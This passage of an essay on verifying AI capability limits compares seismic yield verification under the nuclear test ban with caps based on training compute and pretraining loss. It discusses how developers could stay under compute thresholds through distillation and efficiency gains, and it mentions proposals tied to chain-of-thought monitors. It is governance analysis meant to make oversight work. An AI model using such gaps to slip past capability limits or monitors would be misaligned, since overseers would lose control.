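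Critics of the treaty thought the correction was a mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons appear compliant. Their suspicion was reasonable in principle, since anyone free to choose the correction can make almost any test appear compliant. But seismologists had evidence for the correction that did not assume Soviet compliance. Surface waves largely bypass the hot mantle, and when researchers compared them with P waves, the two countries' tests differed by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that the same method put about as many American tests as Soviet ones above the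 limit, which is what random error would produce if both countries were testing up to the limit.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the random error. US officials usually described the uncertainty as a factor of 2, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. At that uncertainty, an analyst who wanted less than a 2.5% chance of passing a test above 150 kilotons would have had to reject any estimate over 75. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore be testing at up to twice the limit. van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. A violator cannot control random error, but the Office of Technology Assessment points out that a country can exploit a systematic error if it knows about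 the error and the other side does not. Averaging several kinds of seismic wave could cut the random factor from 2 to about 1.5, but would not remove an error in the bias correction.

### Calibration at the test sites

Removing the systematic error required explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of such data only after ratification, and the United States had not ratified the treaty. Until the exchange took place in 1988, Western analysts had very little data to calibrate against. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, studied 96 explosions at the Shagan River site at Semipalatinsk. They could compare the explosions with one another precisely, but they set the absolute scale from a single 1965 explosion, which they took to be 111 kilotons. A 10% error in that figure would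 have shifted every other estimate by 10%. They also found a bias of about 0.15 magnitude units between two parts of the site, enough to make a 150-kiloton explosion look like about 220 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The American method, CORRTEX, estimated yield from how fast the shock wave crushed an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. For the Soviet explosion on 14 September, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic curves that predated the test, very close to the on-site measurements. Ringdal and Marshall independently obtained 113 to 117 kilotons. This was a stronger test of the curves than another good fit to old data, because the explosion had not been used to fit them.

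The on-site method also had errors. At the American explosion in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. Even so, the agreement in Kazakhstan supported the larger bias correction, and therefore the conclusion that earlier Soviet tests had complied. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations, and the Senate unanimously approved ratification. Russia later announced the yields of past tests. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) reports a very good fit between those yields and magnitudes from a fixed network of stations.

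### How far the precedent applies to AI

Yield is a single physical quantity, and physics explains why a larger explosion produces stronger seismic waves. The mantle changes too slowly to matter over the life of a treaty, so a calibration in 1988 could correct estimates from 1976. Scientists could calibrate seismic estimates against chemical analysis of an explosion's radioactive products, which gives its yield to within about 10%.

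AI capability has many dimensions, and no comparable theory connects it to the proposed readings. Perrier adds that AI systems change through training and fine-tuning, and that their performance depends heavily on context, which is rarely a problem in simple physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They see no equivalent that could detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. They also note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may advance considerably while diplomats are negotiating.

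Calibration is a particular problem. Developers could agree to share their models for joint tests, as the two governments shared their test sites, but the tests would not reveal a model's true capability the way radiochemistry reveals an explosion's yield. The scores would be only lower bounds, so a curve fitted to them would systematically underestimate capability and could let through systems that exceed the limit.

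Baker is more hopeful. The strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, and Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checks built into AI chips would face difficulties no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. This is good evidence about the sixth condition, that outsiders can check the reading, but much weaker evidence about what the reading implies. One of Baker's examples is a rule that stops training when a model reaches a set score on an objective benchmark of cyberattack ability. Inspectors might confirm the score without knowing whether a better scaffold would have doubled it.

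The nuclear limit was also easier to verify because it was high. Even a good magnitude formula fails for explosions that produce unusually weak waves. Khalturin and colleagues found that mining and construction blasts, which typically fire many charges in sequence, have magnitudes 1.5 to 2 units below those of well-coupled explosions of the same size. On their scale, a 1,000-ton blast of this kind would look like a well-coupled explosion of roughly 2 to 9 tons. But large nuclear tests are harder to hide than small ones, and 150 kilotons is very large. Small excesses were also tolerable. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-2 uncertainty because they thought an occasional undetected violation would bring little military advantage. An AI limit could allow the same tolerance only if it were set well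 below the level at which a single system would be dangerous.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the treaty limited yield rather than military capability. Seismic magnitude put a usable bound on yield, but yield was a poor proxy for capability. Both countries kept developing new warheads under the cap. Over time, more accurate missiles and better methods of extrapolating from smaller tests made high-yield testing less important. Under a cap on training compute, inspectors who count chips and their hours of use may be able to bound the compute, much as seismologists bounded yield. But they would also have to show that a model trained with that much compute cannot exceed the capability limit, an inference the test ban never required.

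## Training compute as a capability limit

Training compute is the easiest of the proposed measurements to calculate. Each of a model's $N$ parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, every time the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

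operations. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

An inspector can check this figure against the developer's hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and 16,000 of them working at 40% of that speed would need about 70 days for a run the size of Llama's. A developer who declares a much smaller run has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The inspector can also use power meters to check the declaration.

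The link from compute to capability comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. Two years later, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. So compute predicts loss well for a given training method, but a better method can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

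Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that regulators like training compute as a measure because it correlates with capability and risk, it is a single number, outsiders can verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins.

### Thresholds in law and in draft agreements

Existing laws impose extra duties on some developers based on training compute, and proposed international agreements would ban building some models on the same basis.

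| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Duties to publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | In force |
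| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Safety and reporting duties similar to California's | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US federal bill drafted by Anthropic | $10^{25}$ | Classification as a frontier model | Circulating in Congress |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | $10^{24}$ | Prohibition on training, with monitoring of smaller runs from $10^{22}$ | Proposal |

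The compute threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. SB 53's definition of a frontier model allows no such exceptions, though the law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year.

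The laws also differ in which computation they count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) also include the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by another model. The same model could therefore have a higher count under the EU Act than under SB 53.

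The laws use compute only as a trigger, so a threshold that is somewhat too low does little harm. The proposed prohibition at $10^{24}$ depends much more on getting the number right, because if a model trained with less compute can exceed the capability limit, the agreement permits a model it was meant to prevent.

### Why a fixed number loses meaning

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find better training methods, model designs and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined around 40 benchmarks to put about 200 models on one capability scale, then estimated how much of the improvement at the frontier came from more training compute and how much from better software. It found that reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute each year.

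If a capability takes $C_0$ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}.$$

With $g = 6$, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP now will take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ in two. After two years, a developer who has stayed just under a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP can build a system that would have taken $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ with the original methods, even though the inspector's reading has not changed.

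The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues point out that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally, which would inflate the figure. The think tank CNAS earlier forecast that the cost of training to a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. But a slower rate only delays the problem. A tenth of the compute is enough to reach the same capability after 15 months at the sixfold rate and after 20 months at the fourfold rate. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% to 80% of all AI progress. If that is right, compute measures less than half of what a capability limit has to control.

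### Frontier models below the threshold

Until December 2026, this argument relied on outside estimates, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and some with much less. These included models that advanced the frontier of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said relying on the $10^{26}$ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

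Kaplan explained the same day how frontier models could need so little compute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which describes his essay, he wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of capability growth, so total training compute is a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in any training run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research.

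Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence that a training compute limit of $10^{26}$ would not limit capability, since some of the most capable models in the world would comply with it. The disclosure is less informative about how weak the relation between compute and capability is, because Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may need more compute for the same result. Even so, a compute limit fails as an upper bound on capability if one efficient developer can exceed that bound while complying with the limit.

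Anthropic supported SB 53 with its $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he warned in October that the bill Anthropic had drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed threshold at about one hundredth of the $10^{27}$ FLOP associated with leading models. Four days after Sacks spoke on 30 November, it emerged that the training compute of some frontier Claude models is less than ten times the proposed threshold. His concern about costs for small companies still stands, and it grows more serious as the threshold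 falls.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

Compute might still be useful for a limit on how fast capability rises, if capability rose faster only when training runs grew faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests this directly. From August to October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training compute, benchmark scores and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

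METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that training compute had not caused the change. Compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but its growth had not sped up. A regulator watching only the size of training runs would have missed that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled.

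The size of the acceleration is less certain than its independence from training compute. METR says the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Its index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change look larger. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

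### Computation outside the final run

Some of the computation that makes a model capable happens outside the training run that an inspector counts. Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a large model, never releases it, and uses it to write training data and grade answers for a smaller model. Training the smaller model takes $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so its count is ten times lower, even though part of its ability comes from the larger one.

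Developers reportedly use large models to improve smaller ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Large models cost more to run, so companies have a commercial reason to transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one when they can, even without a compute threshold. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, an openly speculative blog post, describes developers distilling one trained model into the smaller members of a product family.

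A law can try to count the missing computation. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The EU similarly counts compute used to generate synthetic data. But the accounting is difficult when one large model has helped to train ten smaller ones. Charging its full compute to each counts the same operations ten times, while dividing it by ten understates the compute each would have needed if built alone. The larger model may also belong to another company, whose customers can collect its answers without knowing how much compute went into it.

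Experiments are even harder to assign to a single model, because researchers try many ideas in small runs before they commit to a large one, and a discovery can improve every later model. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Many needed very little, but among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year.

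### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

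Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. They propose using a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that might be risky. The developer would notify the regulator, and evaluations would then determine what to do. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changes.

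This is a good defence of the EU's approach, where the compute count starts an inquiry and the Commission can also examine models below the threshold. It does not support a compute cap, because a cap has no second stage at which an evaluator could correct the mistake. Even a threshold used as a filter has to catch the models that need attention, and $10^{26}$ no longer does so reliably. A threshold of $10^{25}$ is more likely to catch them for now, but it leaves more models to examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ by the end of 2028.

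A compute threshold can therefore capture many unremarkable models and still miss some capable ones. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of these will be unremarkable by then, while an efficient developer's best model may fall below the threshold. Anthropic's statement that people overestimate its compute also suggests that such projections misclassify some models.

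One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule for every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but the threshold would rise as training runs grew, even though it would need to fall to keep marking the same level of capability.

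### Falling thresholds

A cap could in principle fall as fast as efficiency improves. The following schedule starts from $10^{26}$ FLOP at the end of 2026 and assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year. The last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to complete the largest permitted run in a month at 40% of their top speed.

| End of year | Cap for the same capability (FLOP) | H100 chips for a one-month run |
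|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 95,000 |
| 2027 | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 16,000 |
| 2028 | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,600 |
| 2029 | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 440 |
| 2030 | $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 73 |
| 2031 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 12 |

By 2030 the cap would be below the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. By 2031 a dozen H100s could reach it in a month, and newer chips would reach it faster. Inspectors can find a building with 95,000 chips, but a dozen would fit in an ordinary office. As the cap fell, reaching it would gradually stop requiring the large, visible hardware that made compute attractive to regulators.

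Regulators also have to predict the rate of progress when they set the schedule. If they plan for sixfold improvement a year and the true rate is tenfold, then after three years the cap permits 4.6 times as much effective compute as they intended. METR's finding suggests that the rate can change quickly. The sixfold estimate assumes that capability scores rise with the logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency. If scores start to rise twice as fast without faster growth in compute, annual efficiency growth must have increased from sixfold to at least 36-fold. That is probably too high for Anthropic, given the doubts about its earlier growth, but it shows how badly a fixed schedule could fail. A regulator could instead estimate the rate from recent models, but would learn of a breakthrough only after someone had used it.

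### Caps on total compute

Regulators could instead cap all the computation a developer uses for research and development, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. This cap would also cover distillation within the company. Tadepalli (2026) argues for such rules in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

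His calculation uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress depends on research labour $L$, from people or AI, and on R&D compute $R$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} R^{0.45}.$$

Doubling both labour and R&D compute ($R$) doubles the rate of progress. If a cap holds $R$ fixed, doubling labour raises the rate by only 46%, and labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double it. The cap therefore slows progress considerably, but AI can still supply more labour without new chips for experiments if researchers get more useful work from the chips they already use. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate, it would nearly quadruple the rate of progress at constant R&D compute, but such self-reports are poor evidence. The formula may also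 overstate the effect of labour, since researchers with too few chips eventually run out of ways to test their ideas.

Barnett is sceptical that compute caps alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the 36 improvements in the catalogue. A cap on only the leading developers would also leave others plenty of chips on which to make and use the same discoveries. Epoch AI estimates that those developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

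Capability can also keep rising under a cap on total compute, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips can keep finding better methods and improve its models without breaching the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes restricting certain AI research as well as training. Inspectors cannot verify the research restrictions by counting operations.

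Training compute can support a weaker claim that holds for a limited time. Suppose regulators have good reason to think that training efficiency will improve by no more than a factor of ten over the next year. A model trained from scratch with $10^{23}$ FLOP during that year should then be no more capable than the best model that today's methods can produce with $10^{24}$ FLOP. Assessors could train models with $10^{24}$ FLOP in advance and test their capabilities thoroughly. Any ability they missed would make their estimate of the limit too low, and the claim would not cover a model that had learned from a stronger one. That exception would be hard to police because stronger models are already in wide use.

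## Pretraining loss as a capability limit

A cap on training compute fails when developers learn to get more capability from each operation. A cap based on pretraining loss avoids this weakness because loss measures the model itself rather than the compute used to train it. If better methods or data make a model predict text more accurately, its loss falls, even if the training run was small. But developers change a model a great deal after measuring its loss, and most of the argument over Pachocki's proposal is about how much those changes can add to the model's capabilities.

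### What the number means

Because a loss $L$ is an average of negative log probabilities, it is easier to interpret when turned back into a probability:

$$\text{typical probability of the right token} = e^{-L}.$$

On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has a loss of 0.986, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If the losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right tokens is about 0.37 for GPT-3.5 and 0.47 for GPT-6.2. A few very low probabilities can greatly reduce this mean.

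Pachocki calls a language model a compressor because good predictions allow a text to be stored in less space. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigned a higher probability. A million tokens of the test text would take up about 178 kilobytes with GPT-3.5's predictions and about 137 kilobytes with GPT-6.2's.

Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so a large gain in one ability can barely change it. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a particular ability, such as working out what a piece of code will return, and that a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. The new model has nearly acquired the ability, yet the loss falls by only $\ln 9 / 1000$, or about 0.002. Slightly better guesses at variable names throughout the text could produce the same fall.

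The choice of text matters too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) note that OpenAI's test set comes from the company's own codebase. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off its published curve because their training data made their skill at predicting code a poor proxy for their general abilities. The same could be true of a future model trained on unusually little or unusually much code.

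### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki divides AI development into two parts. Pretraining creates a model's abilities as a by-product of learning to predict a very large dataset. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out the abilities the developer wants. On this view, new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a single number, the pretraining loss, tracks their source. He links several past advances to the losses at which they appeared.

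| Loss on OpenAI's test text | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.40 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI later trained further to make reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Above 0.45 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
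| About 0.76 | 0.47 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 0.50 to 0.51 | Unknown |

He also argues that loss will stay informative longer than benchmarks will. Most modern benchmarks would be of little use for measuring GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Loss can rank all of these models on one scale, provided the test text suits them.

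The mathematical results are the main reason for Pachocki's urgency. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to come one after another once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Better models would then find better ways to pretrain their successors, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written chain of thought.

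OpenAI could reach the window soon. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in nearly two and a half years.

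The table is weaker support for a limit than it looks, because Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. He says nobody could have known in advance where they would appear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who puts it more bluntly, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but points out that many things about the models were improving at once, so the fall in loss may not have caused the jump.

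### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

Pachocki names several problems with his own measure. Developers train on different data and use different test sets, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increased capabilities without reducing the loss.

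The fourth problem is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the loss has two parts:

$$L = H + D,$$

where $H$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and $D$ is what the model still gets wrong. Only $D$ can shrink. If $H$ is 0.3 on OpenAI's text, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the remaining error. If $H$ is 0.6, it removes 38%. Pachocki expects that smaller gains in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A safety margin of 0.05 could then be ample at a loss of 0.9 and much too thin at 0.7.

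Researchers can estimate the floor by fitting a curve to many training runs and extending it to infinite model size and data, but the estimate is sensitive to the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained Chinchilla, got a floor of 1.69 for their text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the same formula to data points recovered from a chart in the 2022 paper and got 1.82. These values do not apply to OpenAI's text, but the 0.13 gap between them is more than half the total improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2.

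### Earlier research on loss and ability

Two studies from 2024 gave the idea much of its scientific support. Du et al. (2024) trained models of many sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on the same data. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size. On some of the harder tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss, measured on different text from OpenAI's, fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The researchers proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

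This supports the view that loss captures what matters about a base model. It also undermines any attempt to infer a safe loss level from past models. Du points out that if abilities appear at tipping points, nobody can predict all of them by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Testing every model with a loss above 2.2 on the harder tasks would have given no warning of the abilities that appeared at lower loss.

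*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models from different organisations. The correlation between the bits per character a model needed to compress text and its average score on 12 benchmarks was around −0.95. Both studies tested base models, before any reinforcement learning that could weaken the relation between loss and performance. The relation is also often far less regular for single tasks than for averages.

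Later work has used the link more cautiously. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao et al., 2025) measures how well a model compresses text relative to the computation it needs. Models of different sizes within one series got similar results, so the measure is useful for comparing efficiency between series, but it was not designed to establish what a model cannot do.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by their loss on one fixed text, which would have been misleading because the models had learned from different data. At the largest scale they tried, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7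 times as efficient.

If that holds at the frontier, loss on a fixed text is least reliable for the kind of progress that has contributed most. A developer who adds excellent chemistry material may get a model that is much better at chemistry but no better at predicting OpenAI's code. Patel and Han used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier run, and they caution that data quality may matter less for large models.

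### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and 凤凰网 report his side-by-side figures for each model's loss and its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
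| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because the companies use different test texts and tokenizers, but the pattern is the same within each company. OpenAI trained its reasoning models, o1 and o3, with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and they score 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3.

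Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the index does not compare the companies on equal terms. This difference does not explain the gaps among OpenAI's own models, and public data closely match the index. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own version of the index, each with a 90% interval only about three points wide.

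A loss limit based on the ordinary chat models would have been far too low. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. A straight line through those two models puts a score of 149 at a loss of about 0.84, so a regulator who wanted to keep systems below 149 might have set the limit there. But o3 reached 149 at a loss of 0.902. Two models are too few for a serious fit, but a better fit to the same kind of model would also have missed this, because o3's extra ability came from a stage of training that those models had barely gone through.

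Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. A developer with a base model at a loss of 0.90 can apply well-known post-training methods and expect to get a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. A better method can make the same base model more capable, and the loss doesn't indicate by how much. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak, even though a low loss is good evidence that it is powerful.

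The timing of the gains fits this account. After reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and turned to reinforcement learning on existing base models instead. OpenAI scaled pretraining up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4 almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training. An inspector who tracked only the loss in those years would have reported almost no progress.

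### A close fit that moves

The evidence for loss looks much stronger in Anthropic's recent models. The company's figures start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and fall slowly to 0.279 for the three Sonnet models. The decline speeds up in 2026. 凤凰网 gives both readings for seven models from June onwards, three of them unreleased.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
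| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.95, and the scores typically lie within 2 points of a straight line. A margin of 5 or 6 points would cover that scatter, but it is too small for the error that appears when the line is extended back to a loss of 0.279. There the line gives about 155, while the Sonnet models scored between 130 and 140. Part of this 15 to 25 point gap may arise because the true relationship is curved. The rest would mean that Anthropic now gets a higher score from a given loss than it did in 2024 and early 2025. The seven models were made within about six months of each other and presumably share much of their post-training, so their close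 fit can't be used to estimate how far the line will move when the post-training changes.

OpenAI's figures changed in the opposite direction. According to 凤凰网, METR estimated that the company's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, while scores on the public capability index had not accelerated nearly as much, so the relationship between loss and capability had changed again. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 AECI points while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, they gained about 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141.

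Part of the acceleration in loss could be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom thezvi cites, suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring loss produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text. thezvi thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Better data for predicting code could also lower the loss on a codebase faster than it improves general ability. Or the gains may be real and general but not yet brought out by post-training, in which case the index lags behind the loss. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

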